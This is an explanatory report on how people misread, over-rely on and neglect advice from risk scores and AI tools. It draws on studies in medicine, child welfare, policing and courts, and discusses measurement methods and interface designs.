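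This shows that the scale is easy to misread, but not that any judge misread it. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) come closer to showing that in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*. They gave 309 American judges, magistrates and juvenile probation staff a description of a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. Only his race and risk level varied between versions. The participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. The average estimate was 17% for a low-risk boy, 37% for a moderate-risk one and 51% for a high-risk one, but individual estimates ranged from 0% to 50% for "low" and from 0% to 90% for "high".

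Nobody knows the true rate for each category, so the study can't show whose reading was right. Some of the spread may also come from different views of the boy's story. Even so, these professionals evidently did not take the label to mean the same level of risk. Their estimates also made a small difference to what they said they would do. For every 10 points higher that participants put the boy's chance of reoffending, they put their chance of sending him to a residential facility after a failed drug test about 2 points higher.

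In the same study, 33 participants said that the tool used in their area reports a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools have no such data. They may have turned a category into a number themselves and later remembered the number as the tool's.

Users also need to know which event the risk refers to. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score. Allegheny County DHS (2024), which runs the tool, describes the score as an aid to deciding which reports to investigate. The score predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. A call screener who took a low score to mean that the child was safe tonight would be misreading it, even if the prediction was accurate.

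### "Nothing found" and "nothing wrong"

Of the 8,920 people the screening tool did not flag, 10 have the disease, or about 1 in 900. A clear result is therefore a good reason to worry less about that disease, but it is not evidence about any other. In the specialist clinic, 100 of the 8,200 unflagged patients would have the disease, or about 1 in 80, so a clear result there is less reassuring, even though the tool and the wording on the screen are the same.

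Labels can make output easier to misread. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. Until recently its lowest rating was "no risk", although a questionnaire cannot establish that a woman faces no risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the new version can no longer give that rating. Officials described the change as part of a long-planned update.

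About 85% of the more than 100,000 women with active cases in November 2024 were classed as facing little risk. If even 1 in 1,000 of that group suffered a serious attack, there would be about 85 victims. In 2022, VioGén scored Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police accepted the score and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

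VioGén is a documented case of a hazardous label but only a possible case of misreading, because the reports do not include what the officers thought the labels meant. The Times found that officers accepted about 95% of the scores. They may have read "low" as "safe", or they may have understood that some low-risk women would be attacked but had no patrol to send. The score itself may also have been too low, which would be a model fault.

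### Confidence in a particular answer

Tools often show a confidence figure beside an answer. The figure is well calibrated if answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, but this average can hide large differences between cases. Suppose the garden centre's app marks 100 diagnoses as 80% certain, half of them from sharp photographs and half from dark ones. It gets 48 of the 50 sharp photographs right, but only 32 of the 50 dark ones. The 80% figure is correct across all 100, but an adviser who can see that a photograph is dark should put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 64%.

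Calibration also does little to help users pick out the wrong answers. A model that is right 75% of the time and marks every answer "75%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figure can't help users decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term "discrimination" for the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In a practical example with a well-calibrated signal, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding more than half of the valid answers.

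A chatbot's model has an internal probability for each possible continuation of its text, but users normally see only the text, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) emphasises. They have to judge the model's confidence from its tone or from a phrase such as "I am 80% sure". In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared these signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by confidence expressed in words and then confidence stated as a number. A percentage in a chatbot's reply therefore deserves less trust than its precision suggests. Terranova and colleagues also argue that people's understanding of hedges varies between languages, so a phrase that works in English may mislead in translation.

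### What people think a language model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's prose whether its answers are right. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and stated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions from a standard exam-style set, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

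People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how well people told them apart using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people reading its explanations |
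|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers to doubt, and most of it never reached the reader.

In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them spot wrong answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of how sure the model was, which is no real difference.

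As expected, the wording strongly affected people's confidence, with "not sure" lowering it and "sure" raising it. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but it is a simulation built from existing responses, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that consistently matched its words to its confidence.

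The choice of questions may exaggerate the overconfidence. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have overestimated its accuracy here. Current models are also much more accurate, which would narrow the gap even if people judged them as before. The effect of length comes from how people read, so it is more likely to persist.

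Two experiments from May 2026 suggest that changing how a model's output is presented does not reliably correct how people read it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays that showed a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Each group's average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.44 and 3.62 on a five-point scale, and the groups did not differ significantly. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of explanation substantially changed how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy. Whether explanations reduce over-reliance is a separate question, because people can read an answer correctly and still follow it when they shouldn't.

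### Why a wrong action does not show a misreading

Suppose two doctors see a flag from the screening tool. The first believes the patient almost certainly has the disease and orders a scan. The second knows the chance is about 8% but doesn't order a scan because the scanner has a three-month queue. If an 8% risk warrants a scan, the second doctor should have ordered one too, but only the first misread the flag. An investigator who looked only at their orders would mistakenly conclude that the second doctor was the one who needed retraining in how to read it.

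Experiments and fieldwork also show that people can get better at judging a model's accuracy without getting better at the task. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, people judged the models' accuracy better but did not answer the multiple-choice questions any better. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they changed a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

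Professionals may also depart from a score because they doubt the quality of the evidence behind it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. They argued, perhaps rightly, that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history and did not account for the context.

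Neither following a score nor ignoring it shows whether a person understood it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial conditions. A judge who cites a high score and passes over a low one may understand both.

### Asking users what the output means

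The direct test is to show users a real output and ask them to explain it in their own words. The investigator then asks what the output rules out and what could still be wrong. The investigator should ask what users would do only after these questions, because people who have already committed to an action may adjust their explanation to justify it. McPhee and colleagues followed this order, asking for the chance of reoffending before asking about placement.

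The investigator writes down the acceptable answers beforehand and uses open questions, since people can learn the right answer from a list of options. Asking about 100 similar cases is useful because someone can repeat "high risk" correctly without a definite idea of what it means.

| Output | Question | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag from the screening tool | Of 100 people with this flag, how many have the disease? | About 8 | About 90 |
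| No flag | What could still be wrong with this person? | Any other illness and, rarely, this one | Nothing |
| Level 5 of 5 on the pretrial scale | Of 100 defendants at this level, how many miss court or are arrested again? | About 35 | 80 or more |
| "I am sure" from a chatbot | How often are answers with this wording right? | It depends on the chatbot's record, which has to be checked | Always |

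The first step should be a simple check that people noticed the output. McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people who failed at least one question about basic details of the case, and 123 of them did not correctly give the boy's risk level. Some may have been skipping through an unpaid survey, but busy staff skip through screens too. A clearer definition of "high risk" will not help someone who never took in the label.

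The test should use people who do the job, because the tool's designers already know what the output means. A small test can find a common problem. If one user in five misreads a label, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one person who misreads it. Estimating how common the misreading is takes many more interviews.

If users explain the output wrongly, the investigator can show a second group the same result with different wording, such as "35 in 100" instead of "level 5", and see whether more of them explain it correctly. If users explain the output correctly but still act wrongly, new wording is unlikely to help. The cause may be a full scanner queue or a rule that penalises staff for overriding the tool, or users may be giving the output too much or too little weight.

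## Measuring over-reliance and neglect of correct advice

Users who understand an output can still give it too much weight or too little. To measure this, an investigator needs four facts about each case: the user's answer before seeing any advice, the tool's advice, the user's final answer and the correct answer. They give two rates:

over-reliance rate = right first answers that turned wrong after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

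neglect rate = wrong first answers that stayed wrong after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Neither rate counts cases in which the user's first answer and the tool's answer were both right or both wrong, because switching to the tool's answer would not change whether the user was right.

A laboratory study from Beijing, published in 2023, recorded all four facts. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. This produced 8,000 pairs of answers.

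| AI's diagnosis | Clinician without AI | Clinician right with AI | Clinician wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 79.9% | 0.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The third row gives an over-reliance rate of about 24% (1.7 out of 7.0), and the second row gives a neglect rate of about 3% (0.3 out of 10.7).

The researchers attributed 132 of the 290 errors that clinicians made with the AI (45.5%) to automation bias, but the same clinicians made about 1,020 errors without it. The AI led them to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and abandon 132 right ones. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, higher than the AI's own accuracy of about 91%.

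The two-week gap makes the 24% less certain than it looks. In the last row, the clinician's first diagnosis and the AI's suggestion were both wrong, yet the clinician was right on the assisted reading in more than a third of those cases. A wrong suggestion cannot have supplied the right answer, so clinicians evidently changed some diagnoses for other reasons. The same is probably true of some of the 132 diagnoses that went from right to wrong.

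Asking users whether they over-rely on a tool cannot replace this comparison. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) likewise treat over-reliance as a behavior, distinct from the trust people feel.

### Agreement without reliance

Agreement with a wrong answer does not show reliance if the user would have made the same mistake alone, and most workplaces do not record what users thought before they saw the advice.

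*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor saw an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor its suggestions.

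When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% of those where the doctor could not, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The first figure alone overstates over-reliance, because doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the suggestion. The estimated effect of seeing a wrong suggestion is the difference, 17 percentage points. Only 98 consultations involved a wrong suggestion, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +36.8 points, so the study is inconclusive about whether the assistant misled anyone.

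Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, licensed it for the study and is among the authors' affiliations. The marking left little room to favour the product, because the doctors who marked the diagnoses did not know which ones came from assisted consultations, and the data are public. The study's main result was that the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. Doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably widened that gap, so the choice of comparison may have favoured the product more than the marking did.

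The raw counts also allow the same comparison for right suggestions, assuming the assistant's main suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations. Doctors matched it in 73 of 89 cases (82%) when they saw it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they did not. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 or 17 when it was wrong. The samples are small, but the doctors seem to have been influenced by the assistant's suggestions without being able to tell the good ones from the bad.

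### Following too often and following at the wrong times

That inability differs from trusting a tool too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two mathematically. They consider only cases where the user's own answer differs from the tool's, because when the answers match, nobody can tell which one the user followed. The user's reliance level is the share of these disagreements where the user goes with the tool.

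One way to measure over-reliance and neglect of correct advice is to compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. A user can fall short of this ideal in two ways. *Reliance loss* is what the user loses by following the tool too often or too seldom overall, even if they choose the best cases to follow it in. *Discrimination loss* is what the user loses by following it in the wrong cases.

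Suppose an adviser at the garden centre disagrees with the diagnosis app about 100 leaves. The app is right on 70 of them and the adviser on the other 30. For simplicity, assume that a sufficiently skilled person could settle every disagreement correctly by looking at the plant, so the ideal is 100 right decisions.

| How the adviser behaves | Leaves on which the adviser follows the app | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
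|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the app at random | 70 | 58 | 0 | 42 |
| Follows only when the app is right, but too seldom | 50 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Always follows | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

The adviser in the first row follows the app exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but gets the worst result. Urging this adviser to trust the app more would recover at most 12 of the 42 lost decisions. To recover the rest, the adviser has to learn to recognize which leaves the app gets wrong. The adviser in the second row can already recognize them and only needs to follow the app more often.

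Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one of them, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected over-reliance, and people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination, so a general warning to be more careful would hardly have helped. The ideal is difficult to estimate because a calculation fitted to an experiment's own data overstates how well the ideal decision-maker would perform, which inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

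Their approach needs a first answer from each user, and asking for one might change how people treat the advice that follows. Another of the three experiments tested this. Some participants saw the AI's prediction of whether a defendant would be re-arrested only after making their own, while others saw it straight away. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

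Where users can't tell good advice from bad, the tool's owner can sometimes withhold the bad advice. In the knee-scan study, the AI did more harm than good on scans where its confidence was low, even though the screen showed the confidence figure and the researchers had warned the clinicians about low ones. The researchers estimated that withholding the AI's advice on 16 of the 200 scans would have reduced the number of spoiled diagnoses from 132 to 77 and the number of corrected ones from 833 to 806. Total errors would have fallen from 290 to 265. The gain on new scans would probably be smaller, because the researchers used the same readings to choose the scans and to estimate the benefit. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same idea for predictions that are less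 accurate for some groups of patients.

### When blind following gives more right answers

A user who catches most of a tool's mistakes can still do worse than one who never checks. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A user who accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones corrects 35 mistakes but rejects 95 right answers. That user finishes with 890 right answers, compared with 950 for someone who accepts everything.

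| | Tool right (950) | Tool wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the answer | 855 right decisions | 15 wrong decisions |
| User overrides the answer | 95 wrong decisions | 35 right decisions |

The user makes 890 right decisions, while someone who always followed the tool would make 950. The user overrides the tool 130 times and is right in only 35 of those cases (27%). On a yes-or-no question, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. This user could match the tool's accuracy only by rejecting no more than 35 of its 950 right answers, since the user corrects 35 of its errors. Overriding is riskier when a question has more than two possible answers, because the user may replace one wrong answer with another.

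The example also explains a puzzle that Guo and colleagues describe. In several experiments, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they trusted it too little. Yet researchers who looked at the errors found that most came from accepting wrong advice. Both findings can be true if people follow the tool in the wrong cases.

Always following the tool can be unacceptable even when it gives more right answers, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm, but 10 of the tool's 50 errors would each do 20. Always following the tool then causes 40 units of harm from ordinary errors and 200 from serious ones, for a total of 240. The user above accepts 12 of the ordinary errors and 3 of the serious ones, and adds 95 needless overrides. If those overrides are ordinary errors, the user's total is 12 + 60 + 95 = 167 units, which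 is less harm than always following the tool would cause, even though the user is right less often.

The errors may also fall mostly on one group of people, who would then get much worse advice than average. In law, professional duties can forbid following AI advice without checking it, however accurate it is on average, and lawyers have faced consequences for filing invented citations.

An owner who wants users to follow a tool blindly also has to know that it is right 95% of the time on the cases those users handle. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that an outside test found the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. If staff had never questioned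 the alerts, their decisions would not have revealed these errors.

### Experiments with planted errors

A deployed tool may make too few mistakes to show how users respond to them, so researchers often plant errors in the advice. In a widely cited 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

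| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the damage done by wrong suggestions, because the baseline is ratings made with right advice, which presumably improved some of them. A comparison with no advice would show a smaller drop.

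In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the word "AI" makes people accept a mistake. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The work deserved 8 in half of the versions and 2 in the other half. A list beside the work showed which answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

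When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave a new mark that was on average 1.4 points from the fair one, compared with 1.6 points when it was labelled as AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the increase at 22%, a small effect of about 0.3 of a point. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. No teachers marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment couldn't measure how far the wrong mark itself moved them from the fair one.

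Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect largely to teachers seeing a harsh AI as capable. This explanation fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated the human marker as more capable than the AI in both versions. The researchers also asked for these ratings after the teachers had chosen their marks, so the teachers may have been justifying their choices.

Sánchez describes a similar experiment with physicians, in which the same wrong advice reduced their accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An investigator who finds over-reliance on a tool should therefore check how staff treat advice from senior colleagues before blaming their attitude to machines.

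A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also paid less visual attention to these cases. Readers can inspect and dismiss a false alarm, but a missing flag gives them no specific spot to check. Investigators should therefore test how users respond to missed findings as well as to false alarms.

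### Whether frequent errors exaggerate the effect

Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong, a rate Sánchez considers far above that of tools in clinical use. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another mammography experiment in which 30% of the AI's ratings were also altered. In another trial, errors planted in three of six medical cases impaired the reasoning of physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI.

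A high rate of planted errors inflates the total number of bad decisions. If users accept half of all wrong suggestions, a tool that is wrong 30% of the time misleads them in 15 cases out of 100, while a tool that is wrong 2% of the time misleads them in one. The share of wrong suggestions that users accept is more useful to an investigator, but the high error rate could raise or lower that share.

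Experiments in which the AI makes many mistakes may underestimate over-reliance, because people who see many mistakes become wary. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an experiment from April 2026, 81.6% of participants who received no warning still noticed that the AI made errors. Users of a tool that is nearly always right rarely see errors that would make them wary.

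Other features of these experiments, however, tend to overstate over-reliance. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, and no patient depended on their ratings. Researchers can also choose errors that are especially plausible, whereas a real tool may make some mistakes that any professional would spot.

Studies of naturally occurring errors generally find smaller effects than studies of planted ones, though their tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. The knee-scan AI was wrong about 9% of the time, and clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis in about a quarter of the cases where the AI contradicted it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

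Published figures also use different denominators. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an older study in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The comparable figure for the knee scans is 1.7%, the share of all readings in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI. The 24% figure counts only cases where the clinician started out right and the AI was wrong.

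A realistic test has to mix a few cases with deliberately wrong advice into many ordinary ones. If the advice is wrong in 2% of cases, collecting 50 responses to wrong advice takes 2,500 cases, which is why researchers so often set the error rate at 30% instead.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Checking takes time, and the rarer a tool's mistakes are, the less often a check catches one. Suppose the garden centre's app is wrong about one leaf in 20, and a two-minute look in the pot catches half of its mistakes. The adviser then spends 80 minutes on checks for every mistake caught. If the app improves to one mistake in 200 leaves, that rises to more than 13 hours. An adviser who stops checking may be using their time sensibly, even though a customer will eventually go home with the wrong spray.

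Some AI outputs take more work to check than others. Sánchez points out that a radiologist can check a flag on a scan by looking at the marked area, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with detecting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the explanation. The effort of checking cannot be the only reason people leave errors in place, because the Greek teachers had the correct answers in front of them and still corrected only part of the error.

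A heavy workload makes advice harder to check. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that earlier research found automation bias more likely when people have too much work, a complex task or too little time. To test whether workload is the cause, an investigator can compare how the same users respond to wrong advice in busy and quiet hours. If they catch most mistakes in quiet hours, they have the skill to do so, and more time would probably help them more than more training.

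Inexperienced users have less knowledge with which to check the tool's answer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries). The AI gave false findings on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

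Taking the tool away from inexperienced users would often be a mistake. In the knee-scan study, clinicians without training in sports medicine were the most easily misled, but their accuracy also rose the most, from 79.0% to 95.5%, while the specialists' accuracy rose from 96.5% to 98.2%. The inexperienced clinicians accepted more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, and most of it was correct.

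The mathematical model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* predicts that users have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to a worse joint result. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an attentive user corrects half of its mistakes and rejects none of its right answers. Together they are right 90% of the time. If a new version is right 88% of the time but the user stops checking, the joint result falls to 88%.

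Dell'Acqua tested the prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the applications. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account in which the writer Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

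Less effort from users does not always make the result worse. Collins asks in the subtitle of the same post whether it might be better for the human to be asleep at the wheel. It would be better for the user in the 1,000-decision example, since most of that user's interventions were mistakes. The time users spend on each case does not show whether reduced effort matters, so an investigator has to compare the joint result with the tool's own accuracy on the same cases.

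### Right advice that people do not use

When a tool is usually right, neglect of correct advice can cause more errors than over-reliance. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists wrongly rated about 20% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion and about 80% of those that came with a wrong one. If those rates held for a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, the radiologists would wrongly rate about 19 of every 100 mammograms despite correct suggestions and only 4 after wrong ones. The rates would probably shift once the tool's errors became rare, and some of the 19 may reflect ordinary disagreement about a subjective scale. Even so, an investigator who looked only for over-reliance could miss most of the wrong ratings.

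The best-known example of a possible failure to use good advice comes from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

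The trial did not establish whether the physicians ignored correct advice from GPT-4 or never received it. They may have asked poor questions and so missed the answers that earned the model 92%, much as members of the public did in the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible reasons, but tested none of them. Calculating a neglect rate would require reading the conversations and counting only the cases in which GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis. The result is also specific to an early model, and the trial did not test whether training in its use would have helped. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care.

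A 2023 experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gives more direct evidence of neglect. They varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions for chest X-rays and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had examined the same image and was likely to share some of their errors. This second mistake can make people overconfident when they agree with the AI, so the same radiologist can undervalue a tool in one case and overvalue it in the next. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI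 than to both.

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two where people were more accurate than the AI, and to underperform it where the AI was more accurate. This pattern is consistent with people being better at judging advice on tasks they already do well. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so they are limited evidence of how people work with current models, and the averages do not show how much of the loss came from neglect of correct advice.

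Results are much better on some tasks. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy that Sánchez describes, doctors using an AI that marked suspicious spots found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. Outperforming unassisted doctors is an easier standard than outperforming whichever of the doctor or the AI does better alone, but it is the comparison that matters to a hospital if the AI cannot do the job alone.

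Neglect has several possible causes. Frequent false alarms teach people to dismiss warnings, as Parasuraman and Riley observed. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may overestimate their own ability, or distrust a machine because they have seen it fail or can't tell how it works. Users may also believe the advice but be unable to act on it.

Before looking for the cause of neglect, an investigator has to establish that the rejected advice was right. Acceptance rates alone prove neither neglect nor reliance. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists used an AI to examine X-rays of children with brittle bones. The majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more, based only on the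 number of overrides, could have left children with untreated fractures.

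## Testing the interface

Some causes of over-reliance and neglect lie in the interface, which the maker can change. To test a change, an investigator gives one group of users the old interface and another group the new one, and shows both the same mix of right and wrong advice. The investigator then compares the groups on over-reliance, neglect of correct advice and time spent on each case, because a change that improves one of these can worsen another.

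Suppose, for example, that with a new screen the advisers at the garden centre correct 6 of the app's 10 wrong answers instead of 2, but accept only 75 of its 90 correct ones instead of 80. They now accept 4 wrong answers instead of 8, but get 81 of the 100 leaves right instead of 82.

### Advice before or after the user's own judgment

Advice shown before the user examines a case can steer what they look for. If users must record their own answer before seeing the advice, they examine the case without that influence, but they may then defend their answer against good advice.

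Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. In an experiment where 199 people answered questions about nutrition, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

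In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They did not take longer, perhaps because they had to look at the X-ray anyway. Answering first could add much more time where a tool would otherwise spare people the examination. If an adviser needs two minutes to diagnose a leaf and ten seconds to read the app's answer, asking for a diagnosis first removes most of the time the app saves.

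Overall accuracy may not change, as in the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Having users commit to an answer before they see the system's therefore makes most sense where following a wrong answer from the system does much more harm than rejecting a right one. It also records the initial answers that investigators need to measure over-reliance and neglect.

### Defaults, alerts and required acknowledgement

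A default is whatever happens if the user does nothing. In 2016, Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported that the share of generic prescriptions in an American health system rose from about 75% to 98% after its prescribing software, which did not use AI, began choosing the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box to opt out. An AI tool that fills in its own answer creates the same kind of default. If the app's diagnosis is already in the box, the adviser can accept it with one press but needs several to correct it. An investigator can leave the box empty for a random half of cases and count how many more wrong diagnoses the advisers catch, and how many more right ones they reject.

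Alerts lose their effect when there are too many. In a 2006 review of drug-safety alerts in prescribing software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Sorting alerts by severity can help. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same information about drug interactions. The first hospital's software displayed every alert the same way, while the second's varied the display by severity. Clinicians accepted 10% of the moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 29% at the second. For the most dangerous combinations, they accepted 34% and 100%, but the second hospital's software did not let clinicians override those alerts, so the 100% is little evidence that they paid attention to them.

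Blocking an action in this way can also hurt patients. In a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a hard stop, an alert that clinicians could not simply click past, against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. If an AI tool triggers the hard stop, its errors will sometimes block the right treatment.

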